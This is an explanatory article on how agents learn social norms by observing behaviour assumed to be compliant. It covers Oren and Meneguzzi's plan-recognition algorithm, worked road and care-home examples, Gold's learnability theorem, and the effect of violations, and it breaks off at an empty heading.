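# Learning norms from behaviour that is assumed to contain no violations

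## How norms can be learned by watching, and what it means to assume that nobody breaks them

Norm identification, or norm learning, is the task of working out which rules hold in a society from evidence about how its members behave. Most of the research concerns multi-agent systems, in which many independent actors (programs, robots, people) pursue their own goals in a shared setting. Agents can break a norm, but they can't break a physical limit such as a locked door. If a norm forbids entering a room whose door is unlocked, a newcomer who tries the handle learns nothing about whether going in is acceptable.

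*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar local rules, describes a new member of staff at a care home who has to find out where to walk without disturbing the residents, when anyone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these rules down. A care robot starting work there faces the same problem.

In many software systems, the designer fixes the norms in advance and every agent gets the full list on arrival. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) explains that this can fail because the communication channel may be too narrow to carry all the norms, the agents may lack a shared vocabulary for them, or the norms may be implicit, so that no list exists. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi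 and colleagues, adds that norms change and that some agents act maliciously, which makes them unreliable sources of information about the norms.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied how to design norms rather than how to identify them. Their example is a group of mobile robots, each with its own programmer. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on, and they don't need a traffic controller or negotiation. One of their laws sends all the robots along a single snaking route through an n-by-n grid. They prove that if all the programmers abide by this law, no collisions occur and each robot reaches any goal within a number of steps proportional to n². Tennenholtz (1998) made the condition explicit, noting that the theory assumes agents obey the law the designer supplies, although some laws might be irrational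 for agents that come from different designers. A designer can make obedience part of the specification, but a newcomer learning the norms has to assume that the strangers it watches obey them, and may be wrong.

### Runs, norms and violations

One task in the care home is the afternoon snack round. A carer fetches the trolley from the kitchen, checks the diet sheet at the nurses' desk, crosses the common room and hands out the plates. The carer can cross the room either along the windows or between the residents and the television.

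A *run* is a recorded sequence of states or actions through which an agent pursues a goal, in this case one carer's snack round from the kitchen to the last plate. Suppose that carers on this round must check the diet sheet and must not walk in front of the television. The first norm is an *obligation*, which requires something to occur in a given context, and the second is a *prohibition*, which forbids something in a given context. The *context* is the task or situation in which the norm applies. Oren and Meneguzzi write a norm as **X**<sub>y</sub>z, where **X** is **O** for an obligation or **F** for a prohibition, y is the task that supplies the context, and z is the subtask or state that must or must not occur. The home's norms are therefore **O**<sub>snack</sub>sheet and **F**<sub>snack</sub>television. A carer who runs past the television to help a resident who has fallen breaks neither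 norm, because the carer is not on a snack round.

A *violation* occurs when something obligatory does not happen or something prohibited does. A *permission* is the absence of a prohibition, so carers may go by the windows because no norm prohibits it. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies these notions, usually takes obligation as basic and defines the others from it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), an act is impermissible if there is an obligation not to do it, and permissible otherwise. This makes every prohibition an obligation to refrain, but an observer can detect the breach of a prohibition sooner than the breach of an obligation to act. A carer breaks the television norm as soon as they step in front of the screen, whereas a carer who has not yet checked the diet sheet may still check it. Cranefield and colleagues therefore record the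 breach of an obligation to reach some point "eventually" at the last step of the path.

Some regularities are *conventions*, which agents follow although no norm requires them. For example, the carers may all serve the window tables first out of habit. In a record of runs, a convention looks exactly like an obligation.

### Three assumptions about compliance

The *no-violation assumption* is that every observed run complies with every norm in force. Two rules follow from it. If a carer did something on a snack round, no norm prohibits it on snack rounds. If a carer finished a snack round without doing something, no norm requires it there. Oren and Meneguzzi use the first rule in the basic version of their algorithm, reasoning that an executed subtask "cannot be prohibited in the context of the parent task".

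These rules are special cases of two principles known to logicians, that whatever is obligatory is true and that whatever is true is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both among the principles that hold for necessity but are clearly false for obligation, because people break obligations and do impermissible things. A learner that assumes no violations treats both principles as true, but only for the runs it has watched. Other members of the society may still break norms in runs it hasn't watched.

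Both rules only eliminate candidate norms. After a hundred rounds along the windows, prohibitions on passing the television and on pushing the trolley backwards both remain candidates. The assumption that nobody breaks norms gives no way to tell which one is real.

A weaker assumption is that most agents comply most of the time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, give it a precise form. They treat a norm as a function ν that takes an agent's history up to some moment and returns 0 if the history complies and 1 if it violates. With M agents and H time steps, a learner's initial belief in the norm is the probability it gives to

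$$\frac{1}{HM}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(1-\nu(h_j^t)\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon,$$

where h<sub>j</sub><sup>t</sup> is the history of agent j at step t and ε is the tolerated frequency of violations. Four carers over fifty steps make 200 histories, so with ε = 0.05 up to ten of them may be in violation. Setting ε to zero requires every history to comply, which is the no-violation assumption again.

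A learner can instead assume that violations occur and that each one is visibly punished. Li and colleagues build this into NormGym. Agents can physically make impermissible moves, but each such move gets a red cross that everybody can see for one time step, and permissible moves never get one. The community can then contain any number of offenders, because the learner can tell their offences from acceptable conduct. When the assumption holds, a single unpunished act is enough to show that acts of that kind are permitted. In one NormGym trial, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. One unpunished move of this kind was enough to refute the belief, but the model kept it while other agents made 173 of them, and revised it only after being penalised for a move of its own.

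Both alternatives are logically weaker than the assumption that nobody breaks a norm. If nobody breaks it, then most agents comply, and it is trivially true that every violation is punished, because there are no violations. The table applies the three assumptions to the question of whether carers may pass in front of the television.

| Assumption | One carer passes the television and nobody reacts | One carer passes it and gets a reprimand | No carer ever passes it |
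|---|---|---|---|
| Every observed run complies | There is no prohibition | There is no prohibition; the reprimand plays no part | The prohibition remains a candidate |
| Most agents comply | Some evidence against a prohibition | The same evidence, unless the learner also models reprimands | Evidence for a prohibition, if passing would have been convenient |
| Every violation draws visible punishment | There is no prohibition | Something the carer just did breaks a norm | The prohibition remains a candidate, with no reprimand to support it |

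The last column shows a limit of learning norms from punishment. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that reviews methods for extracting norms, Alcaraz (2026) notes that observers may struggle to find prohibitions when everyone they watch complies, because there are no violations to detect.

### Why a learner needs some link between behaviour and norms

Suppose the newcomer has watched fifty snack rounds, and every carer went by the windows. Perhaps passing the television is prohibited and they all comply. Perhaps there is no norm and the window route is quicker. Or perhaps carers are obliged to pass in front of the television and they all ignored the obligation. The last explanation seems absurd only if we already believe that people tend to follow their norms. Without that belief, the fifty rounds fit all three explanations equally well.

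Any set of norms can be made consistent with any runs in the same way, by supposing that the agents follow the norms exactly where the runs happen to comply and ignore them everywhere else. An observation supports a norm only if it is more probable when the norm holds than when it does not, and a learner cannot compare the two probabilities without some view of how norms affect behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. They show that behaviour cannot be split uniquely into a goal and a method of planning for it, because a different goal with a differently flawed planner yields the same actions. Preferring simple explanations does not identify the true split either, so the observer has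 to add assumptions that cannot be learned from observation alone. The theorem concerns rewards, so it is only an analogy for norms, but it is a close one, because someone inferring norms does not know how obedient the agent is, just as someone inferring preferences does not know how rational it is.

Some assumption is therefore unavoidable, and the no-violation assumption is the easiest to use. It requires no estimate of how often people misbehave, and a single observed run can permanently rule out a candidate norm. It also suits orderly societies. Earlier observers relied on signs that somebody had broken a norm, and Oren and Meneguzzi adopted the assumption because such signs are scarce where agents largely comply. Watching is also safer than experimenting, because, as Alcaraz points out, an agent that learns by trial and error commits several violations before it learns the norms.

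### False norms and lost norms

A learner can make two kinds of error. It can infer a *false norm*, which is an obligation or prohibition that is not in force. For example, the newcomer might conclude that carers must serve the window tables first, when this is only a convention. The learner can also rule out a norm that is in force, which is then a *lost norm*. If one hurried carer skips the diet sheet while the newcomer is watching, the no-violation assumption forces the newcomer to conclude that checking the sheet was never obligatory.

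A learner can infer a norm that doesn't exist, or miss one that does, even when nobody breaks a norm on purpose. In a simulated orchard, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner wrongly inferred that agents must not move while more than 55% of the river was dirty, a state that did not come up because the other agents cleaned the river so regularly. The same learner gave an average probability of only 0.4 to a real obligation on farmers to pay the agents who cleaned, probably because payment was hard to complete when a farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples. The learner often treated this difficulty as evidence that the obligation did not exist.

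How a learner treats acts it has never seen also matters. Gaus and Nichols, in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, describe two principles people use to fill gaps in a set of rules. Natural liberty allows any act that no rule prohibits, and residual prohibition forbids any act that no rule permits. People who learn prohibitions tend to infer natural liberty, and people who learn permissions tend to infer residual prohibition. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) reports the same pattern across several experiments. It also reports that people who had learned one rule of each kind leaned towards natural liberty, though less so for potentially harmful acts. A learner that assumes no violations learns permissions, since it counts each act it sees as allowed. If it filled the gaps as people who learn permissions tend to, it would treat every other act as forbidden and acquire many false prohibitions.

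The harm a false norm does depends on whether it gets in the way of the work. A carer who wrongly believes they must visit the kitchen loses nothing, because they have to go there for the trolley anyway. A false obligation to start at the window tables makes some rounds longer. Enough false norms can leave no acceptable way to do the job, and an agent in Cranefield and colleagues' model that has decided to comply then gives up its goal. False norms can also harm other staff. Li and colleagues expect the new staff member to enforce the home's rules as well as follow them, and someone who enforces a false norm rebukes colleagues who did nothing wrong.

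When a learner misses a norm, other people are often harmed. The newcomer who skips the diet sheet may be reprimanded, but the resident gets the wrong food. If such harm matters more than wasted effort, an agent can act cautiously. Cranefield and colleagues have their test agent obey a fixed number of the most probable norms, even those less probable than there being no norm, and accept that it may avoid some permitted actions.

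Researchers measure the two errors with precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the inferred norms that are in force, so false norms lower it. *Recall* is the share of the norms in force that the learner has inferred, so lost norms lower it. If the home has four norms and the newcomer infers five, three of them correct, precision is three fifths and recall is three quarters. The two can move in opposite directions as the learner sees more evidence. With five norms in force, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had an average recall of 0.25 and a precision of 0.47 a quarter of the way through an episode. By the end, recall had risen to 0.83 and precision had fallen to 0.32, so about two thirds of the norms it had accepted were false.

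Counting norms in this way can be unfair to a learner. There are only two ways across the common room, so a prohibition on passing the television has the same effect as an obligation to go by the windows. A newcomer who infers the obligation has the wrong norm but will still never take the wrong route. Cranefield and colleagues therefore compute both fractions over plans, the courses of action open to an agent. Precision is the share of the agent's chosen plans that comply with the true norms, and recall is the share of all truly compliant plans that the agent is willing to use. A false norm makes the agent refuse acceptable plans, which lowers recall, while a missing norm lets it carry out forbidden ones, which lowers precision. Low precision therefore points to an agent with too many norms in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's results, but usually to one with too few in Cranefield and colleagues'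 results.

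## An algorithm that treats every run as compliant

Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm takes a set of runs and returns the obligations and prohibitions that none of those runs contradicts. The no-violation assumption is enough to discard candidate norms, but finding candidate prohibitions also requires information about what the agents could have done and did not do. The algorithm gets this from a plan library.

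### The plan library and the plan recogniser

A *plan library* is the set of plans by which agents can reach their goals. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that all agents, including the newcomer, know the same library and that it never changes. They justify this by tying the library to the physical layout of the world. For example, anyone can find out which roads join two towns, but a newcomer may not know where the police enforce the speed limit.

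The library is a *hierarchical task network*, in which large tasks break down into smaller ones. A *method* is a recipe for carrying out one task. For example, one method for travelling between two cities is to buy a ticket, go to the airport and fly. Going to the airport is also a task, with its own methods for going by bicycle, car or public transport. The breakdown stops at primitive tasks, which are single actions. A complete plan is a tree with the overall task at the top and actions at the bottom. Everything below a task in the tree, at any depth, counts as its subtask.

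*Plan recognition* means inferring an agent's plan and goal from its observed actions. Oren and Meneguzzi do this with a parser, a program that recovers the grammatical structure of a sentence from its words. This works because a method that replaces a task with smaller tasks has the same form as a grammar rule that replaces a phrase with its parts. In their example, one task can produce only two sequences of actions, a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> and a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>4</sub>a<sub>5</sub>. An observer who has seen a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and a<sub>4</sub> knows which plan the agent is following and that a<sub>5</sub> comes next. The algorithm assumes that the recogniser returns exactly one plan for each run and that agents do not interfere with each other.

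### What the algorithm does with each run

The algorithm keeps three sets as it works through the runs. The *potential obligations* start full, with every obligation that the norm language can express for every task. The *potential prohibitions* start empty, and so does a permanent list of things that are not prohibited. For each run, the algorithm then takes these steps:

1. The plan recogniser identifies the plan behind the run.
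2. For each task in the plan, the algorithm notes every subtask the agent carried out and every state it passed through. Each of these might be obligatory in that task, so each goes on a temporary list. Each also goes on the permanent list, because a compliant agent has just done it.
3. A planner generates all the other plans that start from the same state and reach the same goal. If they contain something that the agent's own plan does not, the agent could have done it and didn't. A prohibition would explain that, so the algorithm records one as a possibility.
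4. The algorithm adds these new possibilities to the potential prohibitions and then deletes everything that is on the permanent list.
5. It cuts the potential obligations down to those on the temporary list, but only for tasks that occurred in this run. Candidates for all other tasks stay as they were.

In the paper's notation, the last two steps are

$$\mathit{potF}\leftarrow(\mathit{potF}\cup\mathit{pF})\setminus\mathit{notF},\qquad \mathit{potO}\leftarrow\mathit{potO}\cap_t\mathit{pO},$$

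where *potF* and *potO* are the potential prohibitions and obligations, *notF* is the permanent list, and *pF* and *pO* are the possibilities that come from the current run. The symbol ∩<sub>t</sub> stands for the *context-sensitive intersection* of step 5. It prevents a trip to the shops from ruling out an obligation that applies only to trips to the hospital.

With each new run, the learner can only remove potential obligations and only add to the permanent list. It can both add and remove potential prohibitions, since a new run may reveal new alternatives. For a task it has never observed, the learner holds every possible obligation and no prohibitions. The initial set of obligations can be huge, because a norm may refer to a complete state of the world. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million such states, and each is a candidate obligation in each task. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest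 storing only the obligations that have been ruled out.

They also warn in their discussion that the number of potential obligations will increase as more runs come in. If one counts only the tasks observed so far, this is consistent with a set that starts full and only shrinks, because each new task brings its own candidates.

### Four routes from A to D

Suppose four routes lead from A to D. R1 passes the toll and crosses the bridge, R2 passes the toll and goes through the market, R3 passes the toll and goes by the school, and R4 follows a lane and passes nothing else. The two norms for this journey are that drivers must pass the toll (**O**<sub>travel</sub>toll) and must not drive by the school (**F**<sub>travel</sub>school). A newcomer watches one driver take R1 and another take R2, and both comply. The table leaves out A and D, which every run visits.

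| | Potential obligations | Known not to be prohibited | Potential prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any run | toll, bridge, market, school, lane | none | none |
| After R1 | toll, bridge | toll, bridge | market, school, lane |
| After R2 | toll | toll, bridge, market | school, lane |

At first, the newcomer's obligations are impossible to meet together because no route passes all five places. The R1 run removes the obligations for the three places the driver did not visit. It also introduces the other three routes as alternatives, which add possible prohibitions on the market, the school and the lane.

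After the R2 run, the algorithm removes the obligation to cross the bridge, because this driver did not cross it, and the prohibition on the market, because this driver went there. R1 is now one of the alternatives not taken, so step 3 proposes a prohibition on the bridge. Step 4 deletes that prohibition because the bridge is already on the permanent list.

The newcomer infers both true norms and one false norm, a prohibition on the lane. Precision over norms is two thirds and recall is 1. More compliant runs will not correct the mistake, because the lane lies only on R4, which misses the toll.

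In their worked example, Oren and Meneguzzi describe an alternative plan as also pruning some of the potential obligations, but their pseudocode has no such step. The algorithm is better without it. If the algorithm dropped every obligation that some alternative plan does not fulfil, R4 would eliminate the obligation to pass the toll, even though both drivers fulfilled it. The only obligations left would be to visit places that lie on every route, such as A and D, which a driver will visit with or without a norm.

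### Why compliant runs never remove a true norm

When every run is compliant, the learner never rules out a norm that is in force. A compliant agent always does what is obligatory in its task, so a true obligation is on the temporary list of every run in which the task occurs and remains after every intersection. A compliant agent also never does what a norm prohibits, so a true prohibition never conflicts with the permanent list. The learner may still hold too many norms, because it keeps each false norm until a run contradicts it.

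A true prohibition still has to become a candidate before the learner can adopt it. If no alternative to the observed journeys passes the school, the prohibition on passing the school never becomes a candidate. The learner hasn't ruled it out, but may drive past the school on a journey that starts somewhere else.

The algorithm returns every candidate norm it considers that all the observed runs comply with. The result is the strictest set of the candidates that the runs allow, but the runs also comply with every subset of it. The three norms in the example have eight subsets, including the empty one, and R1 and R2 comply with all eight. Two drivers in a town with no norms could easily have taken these routes.

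The preference for the strictest set comes from the algorithm's design, not from the runs. Two hundred more runs along R1 and R2 would not change its output, although they ought to make a difference. If there were no norms and all four routes were equally attractive, each driver would choose R1 or R2 with probability one half. Two such choices in a row would have a probability of one in four, and ten would have a probability of less than one in a thousand. The algorithm checks whether a norm is consistent with the runs but does not calculate how probable the runs would be without it.

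The case for strictness is that it is cautious, and a result from computational learning theory makes this precise. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) studied a learner that starts with every possible clause of a rule and deletes each clause that a positive example contradicts. This learner never accepts a case that the true rule excludes, though it may reject some cases that the rule allows. "Visits the toll" and "does not visit the school" are clauses of the simplest kind, so the norm learner follows nearly the same scheme, except that it adds a prohibition to its set only when an alternative plan suggests it.

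Valiant also gives a bound on how many examples the learner needs. If there are S possible clauses, then after at most

$$2h\,(S+\ln h)$$

examples, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner wrongly rejects no more than a fraction 1/h of the positive examples it can expect to meet. The five places in the network give ten clauses, an obligation and a prohibition for each. For h = 10 the bound is 246 runs. After that many, there is at least a 90% chance that the newcomer would object to no more than one in ten of the journeys that compliant drivers make.

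This guarantee requires the runs to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and it weights each route by how often compliant drivers take it. If drivers rarely use a permitted road, a learner can keep treating it as forbidden and still meet the bound. Valiant's result therefore limits how often the learner misjudges ordinary behaviour without limiting how many false norms it holds.

### Gold's theorem on learning from positive examples

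Compliant runs contain only examples of what the norms permit. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning a language from this kind of evidence, which *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains. A learner receives sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. Every sentence of the language appears at least once, and no incorrect sentence ever appears. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right guess and never changes it.

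This applies to norms if we treat a run as a sentence and the set of all compliant runs as the language. Johnson notes that Gold did not consider streams containing sentences from outside the language, which for norms amounts to assuming that no observed run contains a violation.

A language learner whose guess is too narrow can discover the mistake from a later sentence that falls outside it, but no sentence will reveal that a guess is too broad. Similarly, a newcomer who assumes there are no norms will never see a compliant run that proves otherwise. A newcomer who starts with the strictest norms can drop a false one if someone eventually does what it forbids.

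Dana Angluin later worked out when a learner can avoid guessing too broadly. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) restates her condition that each language must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its sentences that distinguishes it from the narrower languages the learner might otherwise guess. In the four-route network, R1 and R2 are the tell-tale for the true norms, because no stricter norms would permit both.

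By Gold's theorem, no learner can succeed on a collection of languages that contains an endless chain, each language strictly larger than the last, and one more language that contains everything in the chain. Norms can have the same structure. Suppose that drivers may go round in circles as often as they like, and that the possible norms are "at most one visit to the market per journey", "at most two visits" and so on, or no limit at all.

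Johnson's version of the proof shows why a learner watching compliant drivers must fail in at least one of these cases. The learner first sees journeys with at most one visit until it settles on a limit of one. It then also sees journeys with two visits until it settles on two, and so on.

- If the learner keeps up forever, it never stops changing its mind. All the journeys together are what it would see in a town with no limit, so it fails to learn that there is no limit.
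- If it gives up and guesses that there is no limit while the journeys still have at most n visits, it can go on seeing only such journeys. It then fails to learn the limit of n.
- If it stays at a limit of n when journeys with n + 1 visits arrive, it fails to learn the limit of n + 1.

The theorem does not rule out learning norms from compliant behaviour. Johnson corrects similar misreadings in cognitive science. The theorem concerns collections of languages and does not make any single language too complex to learn. The difficulty comes from nesting within a collection. Size alone does not cause it, since an infinite collection in which no two languages share a sentence is easy to learn. Norms nest naturally, because if a society abolishes one of them, every run that complied before still complies.

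The impossibility result does not apply to Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithm. They assume finitely many predicates and constants, so there are only finitely many possible sets of obligations and prohibitions. Gold showed that a learner can identify any finite family of languages, but not some simple infinite families, as *Generation from Noisy Examples* (Raman and Raman, 2025) recounts. The market example also requires journeys of unlimited length. If their length were capped, each set of compliant runs would be finite, and Gold proved that collections of finite languages are learnable from positive examples, a result that *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) restates. The same paper points out that learners who also receive negative examples can identify collections that can't be identified from positive examples alone. For norms, a negative example would be a run that the learner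 can recognise as a violation.

The positive result for finite families doesn't fully carry over either. Gold's learner eventually sees every sentence of the language, but a newcomer may never see anyone take a road that is legal but unpleasant. Even a newcomer who sees every compliant route learns only which routes are permitted, and different norms can permit the same behaviour, as they did in the care home's common room. Prohibiting the lane would leave drivers with the same two routes as requiring them to pass the toll, so no number of compliant runs between A and D can show which norm is in force.

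### Where the false norms come from

Oren and Meneguzzi name several sources of false norms, and more observation helps with only some of them. The simplest is observing too few runs. After seeing only the R1 run, the newcomer falsely believed that drivers had to cross the bridge and avoid the market, and one run along R2 corrected both beliefs.

Another source of spurious obligations is a goal that agents can reach in only one way. Every step of the only plan then occurs in every run, so the algorithm lists every step as obligatory. In the four-route network this happens to A and D. Such obligations do no harm as long as there is no other plan, because an agent fulfils them by pursuing its goal. Oren and Meneguzzi intend to study filters that remove them. The plan library contains the information such a filter needs, since it shows which steps occur in every possible plan for a task, and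 observing those steps isn't evidence of a norm.

Preferences are harder to deal with. If all drivers dislike the crowded market and take the bridge, the newcomer will believe after a thousand runs that the bridge is obligatory and the market forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that some potential obligations may be conventions, which agents follow because the alternatives are worse for them. Differences in action costs create false norms in the same way, and interference between agents can too, for example if drivers avoid a road because other drivers are blocking it.

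Oren and Meneguzzi assume that all agents share knowledge of the "natural rewards" of their world, and give the example of a road that everybody knows is full of potholes. This knowledge could help the learner here, but the pseudocode never uses it. If compliant drivers always avoid the potholes, the algorithm lists the bad road as prohibited, even though the newcomer knows a good reason for avoiding it. A method that compared the rewards of the routes taken and avoided would treat an avoided shortcut as stronger evidence of a prohibition than an avoided detour.

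The algorithm can also infer a false prohibition when real ones block every path to a state. In Oren and Meneguzzi's grid example, norms forbid the states (0,1) and (1,1), and every path to (0,0) leads through one of them. Compliant agents never reach (0,0), so the algorithm lists it as prohibited, even though no norm forbids it. Oren and Meneguzzi consider such errors harmless in practice because compliant agents can't reach these states.

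The false prohibition on the lane is a similar error, except that an obligation causes it. It is also harmless for now, because the true norms and the newcomer's three norms both permit R1 and R2. Precision and recall are both 1 when measured over plans, as Cranefield and colleagues propose.

The error starts to matter when the roads change. Suppose the town builds a link from the toll to the lane, which creates a fifth route, R5. A driver on R5 passes the toll and avoids the school, so R5 complies with both true norms. The newcomer refuses to take it because it uses the lane, and recall over plans falls to two thirds. A new entrance to (0,0) would cause the same problem in the grid. Oren and Meneguzzi rule out such changes by assuming a fixed plan library, although real road networks do change.

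Norms can also change. If the town drops the requirement to pass the toll, R4 becomes legal. The newcomer will correct its belief about the lane as soon as it sees somebody drive there. But if all the drivers in town learned their norms with this algorithm, they all believe the lane is forbidden, so nobody uses it and the false norm persists.

Even in a world that doesn't change, the false prohibition can mislead an agent that is prepared to break a norm. Oren and Meneguzzi accept that a rational agent may do this if it gains more than it loses. An agent that enters (0,0) through (0,1) breaks one norm but believes it is breaking two. If it counts a loss for each violation, it may stay away when entering would have been worthwhile. An agent that enforces norms may also rebuke an agent that merely started at (0,0). The claim that these errors are harmless holds for a learner that always obeys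 its norms and leaves other agents alone, as long as the roads and the norms stay the same.

### Trials on road networks

Oren and Meneguzzi briefly describe an unpublished trial of their approach. They modelled agents driving between places on a network of multi-lane roads, under norms that required or prohibited entering certain nodes and prohibited some types of behaviour, such as turning left. A new agent watched the others and ran an implementation of the algorithm. When all the drivers complied, the new agent identified the obligatory and prohibited states and tasks, but with only a few runs it also returned many false obligations. They give no figures, and the version they tested treated whole plans without distinguishing contexts, so they caution that the trial has limited bearing on the published algorithm.

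*Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems* (Lazzarin, 2013), a master's thesis that Oren supervised, tests a simplified version of an earlier draft of the algorithm. The simulated town had 16 junctions and 30 one-way roads. In each of 40 trials, the program prohibited five roads chosen at random. Three drivers then travelled between random junctions without using a prohibited road, until they had made about 400 moves in total. An observer who knew the map tried to work out which roads were prohibited. The simulation included no obligations or contexts.

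When the observer saw every move, it found all five prohibited roads in nearly every trial and never lost one. False prohibitions averaged close to zero, and no trial produced more than two. They almost always concerned the same few roads, which the drivers found inconvenient. Lazzarin concludes that a newcomer will probably never discover that such a road is allowed unless it tries the road itself. False prohibitions on these roads may therefore persist as the number of runs grows, although an earlier account by Oren and Meneguzzi, which Lazzarin quotes, reported that false prohibitions vanished with more runs.

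The low number of false prohibitions may be partly due to a change Lazzarin made. Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithm compares each run with all the alternative plans, while Lazzarin's observer compares it only with the shortest route that ignores the prohibitions. The observer therefore suspects a road only if it would have shortened somebody's journey. This uses some information about route length and excludes most of the roads that drivers had no reason to use. The original algorithm would keep every unused road on any possible route as a candidate, so it might well have returned more false prohibitions in the same town.

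Lazzarin also tested what happens when the observer misses some of the moves and the plan recogniser has to fill the gaps. Suppose a driver goes from junction 9 to junction 11 through junction 10, because the road from 9 to 13 is prohibited. An observer who sees only every second move sees the driver at 9 and then at 11. The driver could have gone through either 10 or 13, so the recogniser picks one at random. If it picks 13, the algorithm adds the prohibited road to its list of permitted roads, and no later observation can remove it. The observer loses a true norm even though nobody broke one, because the algorithm's guarantee for compliant runs depends on recognising those runs correctly.

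The observer's accuracy fell quickly as it saw fewer moves. With every second move visible, it correctly identified an average of 3.7 of the five prohibited roads. With every third move visible, the average fell to 1.4. With every fourth move visible, it most often wrongly concluded that all five were permitted.

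## What a violation does to the inferred norms, and a repair by counting

A violation, like a run that the plan recogniser misreads, can make the basic algorithm drop a true norm, and later runs can't restore it. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge this and offer a second version that counts the evidence for and against each norm. This version works on the four-route network once the published pseudocode is corrected.

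### One driver who breaks a norm

After one run along R1 and one along R2, the newcomer has inferred two true norms, to pass the toll and to avoid the school, and one false norm, to avoid the lane. A third driver then takes R3, past the toll and the school. The algorithm permanently lists the school as not prohibited and deletes the prohibition on it. If a thousand drivers then avoid the school, the algorithm proposes the prohibition again after each run, because the driver could have taken R3 but did not, and each time deletes it again.

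If the third driver commits a violation by taking R4 instead, the newcomer loses the toll obligation, which is a true norm. R4 avoids the toll, so the intersection permanently removes the obligation. The same run shows somebody using the lane, which removes the false prohibition on it.

| Runs seen | Inferred obligations | Inferred prohibitions | Routes the newcomer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | toll | school, lane | R1, R2 |
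| R1, R2, R3 | toll | lane | R1, R2, R3 |
| R1, R2, R4 | none | school | R1, R2, R4 |
| R1, R2, R3, R4 | none | none | all four |
| R3 only | toll, school | bridge, market, lane | R3 |
| R4 only | lane | toll, bridge, market, school | R4 |

A newcomer who sees only the R3 run infers that the school is obligatory, because the one driver went there, and that the bridge and market are forbidden, because the driver could have gone there but did not. Only R3 satisfies these inferred norms, and R3 is illegal, so precision and recall over plans are both zero.

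Later compliant runs repair some of this. A run along R1 removes the false obligation to pass the school and the false prohibition on the bridge, and a run along R2 removes the false prohibition on the market. Neither run restores the prohibition on the school. The order of the runs doesn't matter, so a newcomer who sees R3, then R1 and R2, ends up with the norms in the second row of the table.

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* reports that three-year-olds also inferred norms from a single action by an adult, even when nothing the adult said or did indicated a norm. The children then enforced these norms against other people who "broke" them.

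### How long a true norm survives

Suppose drivers break a norm on a fraction e of the journeys to which it applies, independently each time. The basic algorithm keeps the norm only if none of the n journeys it sees contains a violation, so

$$P(\text{a true norm survives } n \text{ runs})=(1-e)^n.$$

If drivers break the norm on 1% of journeys, it survives 100 journeys with probability 0.37. If they break it on 5%, the probability is about 0.006. The probability falls below one half after 69 journeys at the 1% rate and after 14 at the 5% rate. In a town with twenty norms, each broken on 1% of journeys, a newcomer who watches 100 relevant journeys for each norm will keep about seven on average.

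Only runs in the norm's context count towards n. A norm for hospital trips can therefore outlast an equally well-obeyed norm for shopping trips because the newcomer sees fewer hospital trips. The rate e also has to include compliant runs that the plan recogniser misclassifies as violations.

False norms disappear in the same way. If drivers follow an optional habit with probability q on each run, the habit survives n runs as a false obligation with probability qⁿ. A habit that drivers follow 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 runs. One that they follow 99% of the time has a 37% chance of lasting 100 runs, the same chance as a real norm that they break 1% of the time.

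The algorithm deletes any candidate norm that has a single exception, and an exception becomes more likely with more runs. When every run is compliant, more runs can only improve the output, but when drivers sometimes break norms, each further run can remove a true norm as well as a false one. Valiant's bound for the network was 246 compliant runs, and a norm that drivers break in 1% of runs has only an 8% chance of surviving that many.

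Stopping early can help if drivers keep norms more strictly than habits. With a norm broken 1% of the time and a habit followed 80% of the time, the gap between their chances of remaining is widest after about 15 runs, at 86% for the norm and 4% for the habit. But the newcomer can't work out when to stop, because it knows neither rate.

The formula also assumes that violations are spread evenly over the journeys. Suppose that 5% of drivers always break the norm, the others never do, and the newcomer watches ten drivers for ten journeys each. The norm then survives if all ten drivers are law-abiding, which has probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The average violation rate is still 5%, but the norm is about a hundred times more likely to survive than with independent violations. So it matters whether a newcomer sees many people or the same few people many times. Oren and Meneguzzi allow the runs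 to come from a single agent, from several or from a mixture.

### Counting instead of deleting

The counting version replaces the sets of potential norms with counters. Each possible obligation has two, *oy* for the times it appeared to be in force and *on* for the times it appeared not to be. Each possible prohibition has a similar pair, *fy* and *fn*.

The plan recogniser and the planner work as before. When a driver does something, that is evidence for an obligation to do it and against a prohibition on it, so *oy* and *fn* both go up by one. When something appears only in an alternative plan, its *fy* goes up.

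After the last run, the algorithm decides which norms to accept by comparing ratios with two thresholds, *OT* for obligations and *FT* for prohibitions:

- It accepts an obligation if *oy*/*on* is greater than *OT*. If *on* is zero, it accepts the obligation as long as *oy* is at least one.
- It accepts a prohibition if *fy*/*fn* is greater than *FT*, or if *fn* is zero.
- If the same thing is now both obligatory and prohibited in the same task, it removes both norms.

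Oren and Meneguzzi describe the last step as a sanity check, but it affects the results more than that suggests. They say an additive rule would work as well as a ratio. They give no advice on setting the thresholds.

### Errors in the printed pseudocode

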